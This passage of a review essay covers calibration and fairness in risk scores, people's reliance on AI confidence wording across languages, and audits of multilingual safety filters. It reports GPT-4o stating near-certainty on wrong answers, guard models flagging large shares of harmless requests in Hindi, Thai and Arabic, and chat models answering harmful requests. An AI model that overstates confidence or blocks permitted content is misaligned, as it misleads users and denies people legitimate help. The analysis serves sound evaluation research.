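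*Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care* (Kanis, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping the race adjustment. By the paper's figures, a 65-year-old white woman with bone density at the usual threshold for osteoporosis and no other risk factors has an 18% chance of a major fracture within ten years, while a Black woman with the same profile has a 7.5% chance. A calculator without race would overestimate the Black woman's risk and could lead doctors to prescribe drugs she doesn't need. Kanis and colleagues also point out that FRAX with the adjustment is about equally well calibrated for every group, and that the number of hip fractures is mostly 80–90% of the number predicted.

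Kanis and colleagues have the better argument on calibration. A single calculator would presumably put both women between 7.5% and 18%, too high for one and too low for the other. The task force also objected that FRAX predicts poorly which women will have a fracture, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.57 for major fractures in women aged 50 to 64. But removing race wouldn't help with that, because it would multiply every Black woman's score by about the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

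The choice of fracture as the target is more open to question. *Race, Ethnicity, and Mortality Following Major Osteoporotic Fracture* found that the odds of dying within a year of a major fracture were 42% higher for Black women than for white women. A fracture may therefore do more harm to a Black woman, and a score that predicts only fractures would not reflect this. In the example, the Black woman's fracture risk is 42% of the white woman's, so her risk of a fracture followed by death within a year would still be lower, at roughly 60% of the white woman's.

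Broad racial categories also combine people with different risks, so a correction for "Asian" patients in one country may be wrong in another. FRAX tended to overestimate fractures among Asian people in several Western studies, but *Ten-year re-validation of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX®) in Taiwan* found that Taiwan's own version underestimated fractures when it included bone density.

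One possible compromise is to replace race with information about where people live. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* compared models that used race, neighbourhood data or both, and found broadly similar calibration in all three. The study can't show whether the predicted risks were right in absolute terms, because the researchers chose how many participants with cancer to include. British developers took the opposite approach to the task force. According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, newer versions of the QRISK heart score include both ethnicity and deprivation, after older scores proved unevenly calibrated across ethnic groups.

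### Gaps in the records

Records of outcomes can be less complete for some groups than for others. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups develop a disease, but doctors diagnose every case in one group and only 60% in the other. A model that predicts 10% and 6% will look perfectly calibrated, and recalibrating a model that correctly predicts 10% for both groups to match the records would make it worse. Hip fractures are less affected by this problem than most outcomes because they nearly always lead to hospital treatment.

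The inputs to a risk score can also be recorded unevenly. *Against reflexive recalibration* gives the example of records that note a relative's cancer only if the relative died of it. An entry in those records indicates a higher risk than the same entry in records that include every case. Adjusting the final score could correct the average but would leave the faulty input in place, so it is worth finding the cause of a gap before correcting it.

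Unequal records might even make a model look better for a disadvantaged group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients. When the researchers compared Black patients only with similar white patients, the AUROC for white patients rose to 0.88–0.89 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Black patients in the study varied more in their risk, which makes ranking easier. The researchers suspect unequal care and recording, but the result shows only that the mix of patients affects the AUROC.

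Researchers can check calibration only for groups that records identify. The "Unknown" patients in the intensive-care study have only a missing entry in common, and some may have been too ill to give their race. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a study of lung disease, inferred ethnicity from surnames and had only 107 examinations of Black patients, too few for a conclusion. *Testing the Transportability of the Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator in Canada (Quebec)* put East Asian and Aboriginal patients in a single category of 18 people. Recalibrating for that category gives both populations the same correction, even if their risks differ.

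## Experiments on how people use stated confidence

Calibration matters to a person only if it changes what the person does. People who ignore a chatbot's stated confidence don't benefit when it is accurate, and overconfidence does little harm to those who have learned to discount it. Experiments with human participants can measure both effects.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system and could change their answer. The advice came with a label in Italian, such as "the system is highly confident", and was right for half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice (high confidence when right, low when wrong), and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven others the researchers reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by only 2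 points. Participants tended to follow wrong advice that sounded confident and to reject correct advice that didn't.

This shows that people act on stated confidence. But reversing the labels lowers AUROC from 100% to 0%, whereas the decision models' AUROC was only about 4 points lower in Tamil than in English, a gap that would presumably affect users much less.

### Learning to correct a biased score

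People can learn to correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 participants an AI system's confidence in 50 answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right and then immediately learned whether it was. In the overconfident version, right answers typically came with about 88% confidence and wrong ones with about 50%. Participants judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Participants learned about as well from an underconfident system, but when high confidence signalled a probable error, 44% failed to learn the pattern.

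Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the system states a confidence of $c$, the participant believes that the answer is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the participant's general trust in the system and $w$ is how strongly the participant responds to changes in confidence. Someone who takes the stated number at face value has $b=0$ and $w=1$. On average, participants started with $b$ at about 0.60 and $w$ at about 0.69. With these values, they would treat a stated 90% as 89%, 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%, so they believed high confidence but discounted expressions of doubt. After each answer, $b$ changes by $\alpha(g-v)$, where $g$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. The value of $w$ changes in a similar way.

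A Swahili speaker could therefore learn to correct for an overconfident chatbot, given enough feedback. But chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right. The experiment also gave each participant a system with one constant bias, whereas someone who reviews answers in several languages would have to learn a separate correction for each.

### Words of certainty in five languages

When chatbots express confidence, they usually do so in words. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this wording in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, using 7,494 parallel exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to add a phrase such as "It might be" or "It must be" to each answer. Speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, where strong meant complete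 or nearly complete certainty.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The last two rows come from an experiment with bilingual people, which is described below and did not include Mandarin.

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the exam questions | 81.0% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 75.8% |
| Answers that included a phrase of certainty or doubt | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |
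| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% | – |
| Chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a person relies on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% | – |

GPT-4o was overconfident in all five languages, since at least 11% of the answers it worded with near-certainty were wrong. This error rate was 4 to 7 points higher in the other languages than in English. GPT-4o was also 3 to 5 points less accurate in those languages, which could explain most of the difference, as it didn't use strong phrases correspondingly more selectively.

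Although the questions were parallel across languages, the comparison is not strictly matched. GPT-4o often left out the phrase, especially in English and Mandarin, and Rathi and colleagues excluded those answers, so the English and French figures rest on different selections of questions.

GPT-4o also used strong wording more often in some languages than in others, with strong phrases making up 42% of phrases in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Multiplying these shares by the error rates implies that about 5% of the English answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 14% of the Mandarin answers. In Japanese, 59% of phrases were weak. These differences broadly match linguists' findings that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, while German and Mandarin speakers more often express certainty.

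### The same people in two languages

Rathi and colleagues tested whether more hedging in Japanese makes readers more careful. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?" Each question appeared above the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "It is most likely". Participants chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer themselves later.

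The Japanese speakers relied on the system more in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was strong, moderate or weak. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between Japanese and English speakers can't explain the result. French and German speakers treated weak and moderate phrases about the same as in English.

The likely reason is that a hedge carries less information in a language where people hedge often. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. In one language it hedges on 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so a hedged answer is right half the time. In another it hedges on 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so a hedged answer is right 75% of the time. It therefore makes sense for readers to rely more on hedged answers in the second language. To help Japanese users catch errors, developers have to make the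 model hedge more selectively, because hedging more often would weaken the signal further.

The choice of phrases may also explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in English were "It could be" and "There is a possibility that it is". In Japanese, they included the equivalents of "I think it is" and "I think that is correct". These are closer to "I believe it is", which the English raters classed as moderate.

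Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese speakers' greater reliance cancels out the benefit of more hedging. Their measure of risk, in the last row of the table, can't establish this because it covers only strongly worded answers. The measure would be the same whether GPT-4o hedged on 10% or 90% of Japanese answers. At most 41% of the Japanese phrases were strong, so at most 4.8% of answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on by the reader. The same calculation gives 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. A full comparison would also have to include hedged errors that readers believed anyway.

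GPT-4o's errors account for just over half of the extra risk from strongly worded answers in Japanese compared with English. The rest comes from readers, who relied on strong wording more often in Japanese. If they had relied on it only as often as in English, the risk would have been 9.9% instead of 11.7%. These figures are rough estimates because they combine error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions.

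There seems to be no replication with current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which would lower the risk in every language, but Japanese speakers probably still read hedges the same way. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) suggests that translations of "probable" and "very likely" may also differ in strength between English and Chinese, though its participants were all in the United States. Developers therefore can't assume that a translated phrase conveys the same confidence as the original.

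Trust can also differ by language when a system states no confidence. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026), Spanish participants were less inclined than Chinese ones to trust ChatGPT's revisions of translated messages. The experiment moved the two groups' opinions of these revisions in opposite directions. The researchers attribute this to culture, but the Spanish and Chinese revisions may have differed in quality. They also found signs of excessive trust, apparently because fluent wording hid imprecise meaning.

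### Prediction sets that helped some groups more

A system can also communicate doubt by showing a person a conformal prediction set instead of a single answer. Using a separate threshold for each group can equalise coverage, which is how often the set contains the true answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* tested whether people make equally good decisions about each group when coverage is equal.

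The researchers recruited 600 people online for three tasks:

- identifying a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, with 20 options
- identifying a person's occupation from a short biography, with 10 options
- identifying the emotion in an actor's voice, with 8 options

The groups consisted of the people in the photos, biographies and recordings, not the participants. Some participants had no help, while others saw prediction sets based on either one shared threshold or a separate threshold for each group. Both kinds of set had a coverage target of 90%. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

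The researchers measured benefit as the odds of a right answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. The last two rows of the table show the ratio of the largest group benefit to the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| | Photos, by age | Biographies, by gender | Voices, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coverage gap, shared threshold | 11.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
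| Largest coverage gap, separate thresholds | 2.6 points | 0.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Largest gap in average set size, shared threshold | 0.75 options | 0.03 options | 0.07 options |
| Largest gap in average set size, separate thresholds | 3.16 options | 0.43 options | 0.71 options |
| Ratio of benefits, shared threshold | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Ratio of benefits, separate thresholds | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

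Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal in all three tasks. In the photo task, compared with no help, they raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photos of younger people but lowered them by 9% for photos of older people. A shared threshold had raised the odds for older people by 8%. Neither figure for older people was statistically significant, because few of the photos showed them, but the effect went in the same direction in all three tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

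If a model is less accurate for one group, the only way to include the true answer more often is to add options to that group's sets. The easier group's sets shrink at the same time, because a shared threshold had given them more coverage than the target. A set of six options narrows a participant's choice much less than a set of one, so equal statistical reliability doesn't guarantee equal benefit.

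### Equal set sizes

The researchers recommend equalising the average size of the sets instead, because benefits were generally more equal where set sizes were more similar. This gives up equal coverage. In the photo task, set sizes were more similar with the shared threshold, but coverage differed by up to 11.4 points between age groups. Participants saw a stated coverage of 90%, which was too high for at least one age group. Equalising set sizes can therefore bring back the kind of miscalibration that separate thresholds are meant to remove.

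The evidence for equal set sizes is also weaker than the evidence against equal coverage. No method in the experiment forced the sizes to be equal, so the recommendation rests on a correlation. A third method, which fixed the average set size over all cases, is a counterexample. In the biography task, its sets for women and men differed by only 0.01 options on average, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, about the same as with separate thresholds.

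A follow-up, *Beyond Procedure*, tested more methods by having language models make the decisions in place of people. More equal coverage again went with less equal benefits, while more equal set sizes went with more equal benefits. The simulated results matched the human results in direction but not in size. In the voice task, separate thresholds made the benefit 79% larger for one gender in the simulation, compared with 28% among people. *Beyond Procedure* recommends setting a separate threshold for each cluster of similarly difficult answers, such as emotions that are hard to recognise, and using the same thresholds for every group of people. This kept the sets useful while reducing differences in their size. In the biography task, however, the methods that set thresholds by group raised overall accuracy the most, even though they weren't the most equal.

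For languages, the better choice probably depends on how the sets are used. If software acts only on sets with a single answer, as in the test on African news articles, equal coverage limits its mistakes. If a person has to choose from the set, a long list for every Somali article may satisfy the guarantee but be of little use.

### From crowdworkers to doctors

The participants in the reliance and prediction-set experiments were crowdworkers with no stake in the answers beyond their pay. They couldn't question the system or draw on years of experience with the task. Their behaviour can't show how often a nurse would accept a wrong dose, or whether a loan officer would look more closely at an uncertain case. The reliance study also covered no low-resource languages. A capital city is easy to look up in French or Japanese, but a Yoruba speaker may find little to consult in Yoruba and so rely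 more on a chatbot.

A large experiment with physicians did similarly find that equally reliable advice didn't bring equal benefits. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photos, then saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate across skin tones. The system didn't state its confidence, so the experiment tested equally accurate advice, not calibration.

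On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians and from 27% to 36% among dermatologists. But they also widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points among primary-care physicians, though not significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so are less able to judge a suggestion there. If so, how much a patient benefits from reliable advice depends partly on how well the doctor can check it.

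The order of the buttons on the screen also affected accuracy. Physicians could adopt the system's suggestion as their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or keep their list unchanged. When the button for adopting the suggestion came last instead of first, accuracy with the system's help was 7 points lower among primary-care physicians and 12 points lower among dermatologists.

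## Audits of safety filters by language and dialect

Researchers audit safety filters by counting wrong decisions in each language or dialect. A filter blocks a message or lets it through before anyone sees the confidence behind its choice, so the people affected usually can't reject the decision, whereas a doctor who sees an AI system's suggestion can.

### From a score to a block

Many current filters are guard models, which read a request or a reply and write a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to turn the verdict into a probability. Before a guard model writes its verdict, it computes a raw score $z$ for each possible word. The probability of harm depends on the scores for the two verdicts:

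$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

If "unsafe" scores one point higher than "safe", the probability of harm is 73%. Software blocks the message when this probability reaches a threshold. An operator who accepts the model's written verdict effectively uses a threshold of 50%.

Lowering the threshold increases false positives (harmless messages blocked) and reduces misses (harmful messages let through). Either rate can mislead on its own. For example, a filter that blocks nothing has no false positives, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for guard models, highlights low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful prompts.

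A safety filter's false positives silence users, and its misses leave them exposed to abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

### African American English

The best-known evidence of dialect bias predates guard models. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two 2019 studies of classifiers trained on tweets labelled by people. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all of them flagged African American English at a substantially higher rate than Standard American English.

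These figures are rates of flagging, not of error, so a real difference in how many tweets were abusive could explain part of the gap. But Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect each tweet was probably in, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive. Unless the information made them too lenient, some of the original labels must have come from misreading the dialect.

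Recalibrating to the same labels can't correct this, but choosing different annotators might. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on such labels could wrongly flag text in the dialect and miss anti-Black abuse.

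Filters also have trouble with slurs that a group has reclaimed, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." The 2021 study that introduced HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detection, tested four models, including two commercial moderation services. The models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with swearing. Swearing for emphasis is common in ordinary text, so the models' training data probably included many harmless examples.

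Newer models have reduced this problem but not solved it. In a test by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models released in 2025, flagged 52% of sentences of the same kind. The error rates from 2019 may not apply to guard models, but these models also learn from labelled examples and can pick up the same mistakes.

### Overconfident guard models

Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They defined confidence as the probability of the model's verdict, so a guard model can be overconfident when it labels a message harmful or when it labels one harmless. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and others gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for chatbots' replies.

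Newer guard models have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the share of harmless prompts flagged by each of nine models on a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 12% |
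| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 72% |

LLaDA-Guard, which did best on calibration, is the researchers' own model. It estimates how probable the message would be if it were harmful and if it were harmless, then compares the two, rather than generating a verdict directly. To convert this comparison to a probability, it assumes that harmful and harmless messages are equally common. If only 2% of messages were harmful, a message rated 90% likely to be harmful would have about a 16% chance of being so.

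ECE values depend on how researchers measure them. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0%. The ranking of models within one study is therefore more informative than a comparison between studies.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model tends to miss harmful text or flag harmless text. ShieldGemma 2B and Granite Guardian 2B are both badly calibrated, but on the benchmark of harmless prompts ShieldGemma flags almost nothing and Granite flags nearly three-quarters. On one set of chatbot replies, ShieldGemma's F1, a measure that penalises both errors, was only 26% at the usual 50% threshold, which implies it caught roughly 15% of the harmful replies. It still ranked harmful replies above harmless ones quite well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more.

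Neither study reports calibration figures for each language. The closest evidence is Du and colleagues' finding that decision models were much more overconfident on content-safety tasks in Swahili than in English.

### Five systems in eleven languages

The most detailed comparison of filter errors by language is the audit that Sabadin and colleagues published in October 2026. Sabadin and Harding are founders of Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises the company. The team tested none of Tuteliq's products, but they recommend judging a message by what it does instead of which words it contains, an approach that Tuteliq uses. Other researchers can check the error rates because the test sentences are public and the code and outputs are available.

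The audit used HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. It compared two kinds of sentence:

- Implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs, swearing or explicit insults. There were about 140 of these sentences per language.
- Harmless sentences that share words with hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to object to it. There were about 900 per language, though the guard models saw only a sample of them in most languages.

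Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The table shows results for the two larger guard models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard. AUROC here is the chance that an implicitly hateful sentence scores above a harmless one. The last column shows the average of individual native speakers' accuracy on the hateful sentences and their accuracy on the harmless ones, using the same sentences.

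| | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: AUROC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUROC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 84% | 60.7% | 0.7% | 87% | 99% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 81% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 82% | 93% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 80% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 79% | 70% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 80% | 61.2% | 5.7% | 77% | 85% |
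| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 59% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 59% | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 54% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54% | 92% |

Qwen3Guard 8B missed 9% of implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it online. These differences are too large to be sampling error. The sentences were also understandable, since native speakers classified most of them correctly. The exception was French, where native speakers called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

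An audit that reported only false positives would have reached the opposite conclusion about Hindi. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, because they flagged less of everything in Hindi. The word list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and could not match text in Latin letters.

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language tested, and it missed almost three times as much hate in Arabic as in any other language except Hindi. Its developers trained it on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

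Larger models helped most in languages where the filters already worked. In the other nine languages, average AUROC rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. The conventional toxicity classifier, with an AUROC of 64%, ranked the Hindi sentences better than any of the guard models, so the difficulty lies in the guard models' training rather than in the language or script.

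Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify messages mainly by their wording. This conclusion fits the high false positive rates in English, where the models certainly understand the sentences. The results in Arabic and Hindi are equally consistent with poor comprehension of the text.

The rates are probably higher than ordinary users would experience, because the harmless sentences are meant to resemble hate speech. Developers also built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts about other people. But none of the eleven languages is truly low-resource, so the audit may understate how much worse filters do in languages such as Yoruba.

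### When a new threshold helps

The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 42% of harmless sentences and missed 54% of hate in French, compared with 58% and 25% in Portuguese. At first, this looks like a simple calibration problem, because an operator could equalize the false positive rates by setting a separate threshold for each language.

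That would change which error French speakers suffer without making the filter much better. A filter that blocks a random 30% of messages flags 30% of harmless messages and misses 70% of harmful ones. Whatever share it blocks at random, its two error rates add up to 100%. The classifier's error rates in French add up to 96%, so it is hardly better than chance.

AUROC shows how much a new threshold could achieve. If a higher score never means a lower risk, a filter with an AUROC of $A$ has a best threshold at which the two error rates add up to

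$$\text{at least } 2(1-A) \quad \text{and at most } \sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

The table applies these limits to the audit's results. Where the filter's existing threshold does better than the upper limit, the table uses the threshold's result instead.

| | AUROC | Sum of error rates, threshold used | Sum of error rates, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, English | 87% | 61% | 26–51% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 84% | 35% | 32–35% |
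| Toxicity classifier, Portuguese | 62% | 82% | 76–82% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 59% | 92% | 82–91% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin letters | 54% | 97% | 92–96% |
| Toxicity classifier, French | 53% | 96% | 94–96% |

PolyGuard's threshold is clearly too low for this task in English. The model ranks English sentences slightly better than Qwen3Guard 8B does, but it flags more than twice as many harmless ones. Raising the threshold would remove many of these false positives, but PolyGuard would then miss more than the 0.7% of hate it misses now.

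No threshold can make Qwen3Guard 8B work well in Arabic. Lowering its miss rate from 63% to 9%, its rate in English, would mean flagging at least 73% of harmless sentences. Recalibrating its scores would make them more accurate as probabilities but no more useful, because most messages would get a score close to the overall share of hateful messages. Reducing both kinds of error would require a model that is better at Arabic.

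If a filter already ranks messages well, resetting its threshold can take very little data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested detectors for harmful requests in six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold than one chosen on high-resource languages. An operator would still need many more examples to measure the resulting error rates.

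An audit should therefore measure AUROC in each language first. If AUROC is high but the errors are mostly false positives or mostly false negatives, the operator should change the threshold. If AUROC is close to 50%, the operator needs a different model or human reviewers who speak the language.

### A guard model that blocks too much

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives error rates that the developers measured themselves for two guard models Astroware AI released in July. To avoid false positives, they generated a harmless request for each type of harmful one, on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that the models couldn't rely on alarming words. They then translated both kinds into 46 languages.

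The developers translated both harmful and harmless requests because, when they had translated only the harmful ones, the model learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

The new models miss few harmful requests in any group of languages, but in two groups they flag most of the safe ones.

| | Safe requests flagged, 0.8B model | Harmful requests missed, 0.8B model | Safe requests flagged, 4B model | Harmful requests missed, 4B model |
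|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European / Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

On the same test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages and 22.1% in English, making it about three times as likely to flag a safe request in an Indic language. The developers compare the 68.5% with an English false positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks and raises the ratio to about sixteen.

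The "Indic" row also seems to cover only Hindi, and the "Southeast Asian" row only Thai. The developers report overall false positive rates of 23.9% and 19.2% for the two models. The rates in the table average to exactly those figures if they come from PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in 17 languages. Hindi and Thai are the only languages in the benchmark from their respective groups, so the results may not hold for others such as Tamil or Vietnamese.

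The developers blame the false positives in Indic and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful training examples, but this can't be the main reason. Only 28.7% of the Indic examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones were harmful, compared with 45.4% of the English ones. However, the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%), where the models flagged about as many safe requests as in English, or fewer. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause missed harmful requests than false positives.

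A higher threshold for Hindi might help, since the smaller model misses few harmful requests and a small increase in misses could be acceptable. The developers already tuned separate thresholds for different categories of harm, so tuning them for each language as well would be an easy experiment. This may not be enough, because the two error rates add up to 74% in the Indic row, compared with 22% in English, which suggests that the model also separates safe from harmful requests less well in Indic languages.

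Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could in principle explain some of these errors. When the developers reviewed 1,420 errors on English benchmarks, they judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false positives. They applied their own safety rules, which probably favours their model, but still counted nearly all of the false positives as real errors.

HaloGuard's miss rate in Arabic is much lower than Qwen3Guard's 63%, but the two models were also given different tests. A request for help with a crime usually states what the person wants, while implicit hate depends on what the writer leaves unsaid. HaloGuard's developers also required Hindi translations to be in Devanagari, so their results may not apply to people who type Hindi in Latin letters.

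### Ten African languages

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested filters in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They used a language model to write scenarios set in particular African countries, with two safe and two harmful requests per scenario. For a scenario about fraudulent fundraising for refugees in Goma, one safe request was about how to register a charity there. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected machine translations of them.

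Each language had about 1,000 test requests, and the three annotators all agreed on whether a request was safe in 98.8% of cases on average, so the requests were much clearer than HateCheck's sentences. Nearly half of the guard models still had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less, when random guessing would have scored about 50% because about half of the requests were safe.

Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guard models more often flagged safe ones. An operator who switched filters could therefore replace one type of error with the other. Larger models weren't reliably better, as the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter version.

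General-purpose models did better than guard models. The leading closed models made far fewer errors of both kinds, and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, had an F1 of 90.6%. The guard models may have done worse partly because Azime and colleagues gave all the models standardised instructions for consistency, whereas guard models normally work with the format their developers trained them on.

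Suitable training data also made a large difference. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on their own examples, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. But the test requests came from the same process as its training data, which gave it an advantage over the other models.

A smaller comparison also found worse results in Swahili. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guard models' verdicts on chatbot replies with human labels, using 50 harmful prompts in each language. The verdicts matched the labels 100% and 88% of the time in Korean, but only 70% and 64% in Swahili. The annotators read the replies in Korean translation, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement in Swahili. The figures also combine harmful replies that the guard models missed with safe replies that they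 wrongly flagged.

### Models that fail most often in English

Chat models are not always safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests, using 315 requests in each of ten languages. Earlier work with the same requests had found that models were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But 22 of the 61 model configurations tested in the 2026 study gave unsafe answers most often in English.

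The pattern varied strongly by developer. It appeared in all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of 5 for Anthropic's Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models more often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

The count of 22 configurations overstates how widespread the reversal is, because a configuration is one model run at one level of randomness, and most models appear at four levels. The 16 Grok configurations come from four models, and the 4 DeepSeek configurations come from one. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its gap between languages is probably small.

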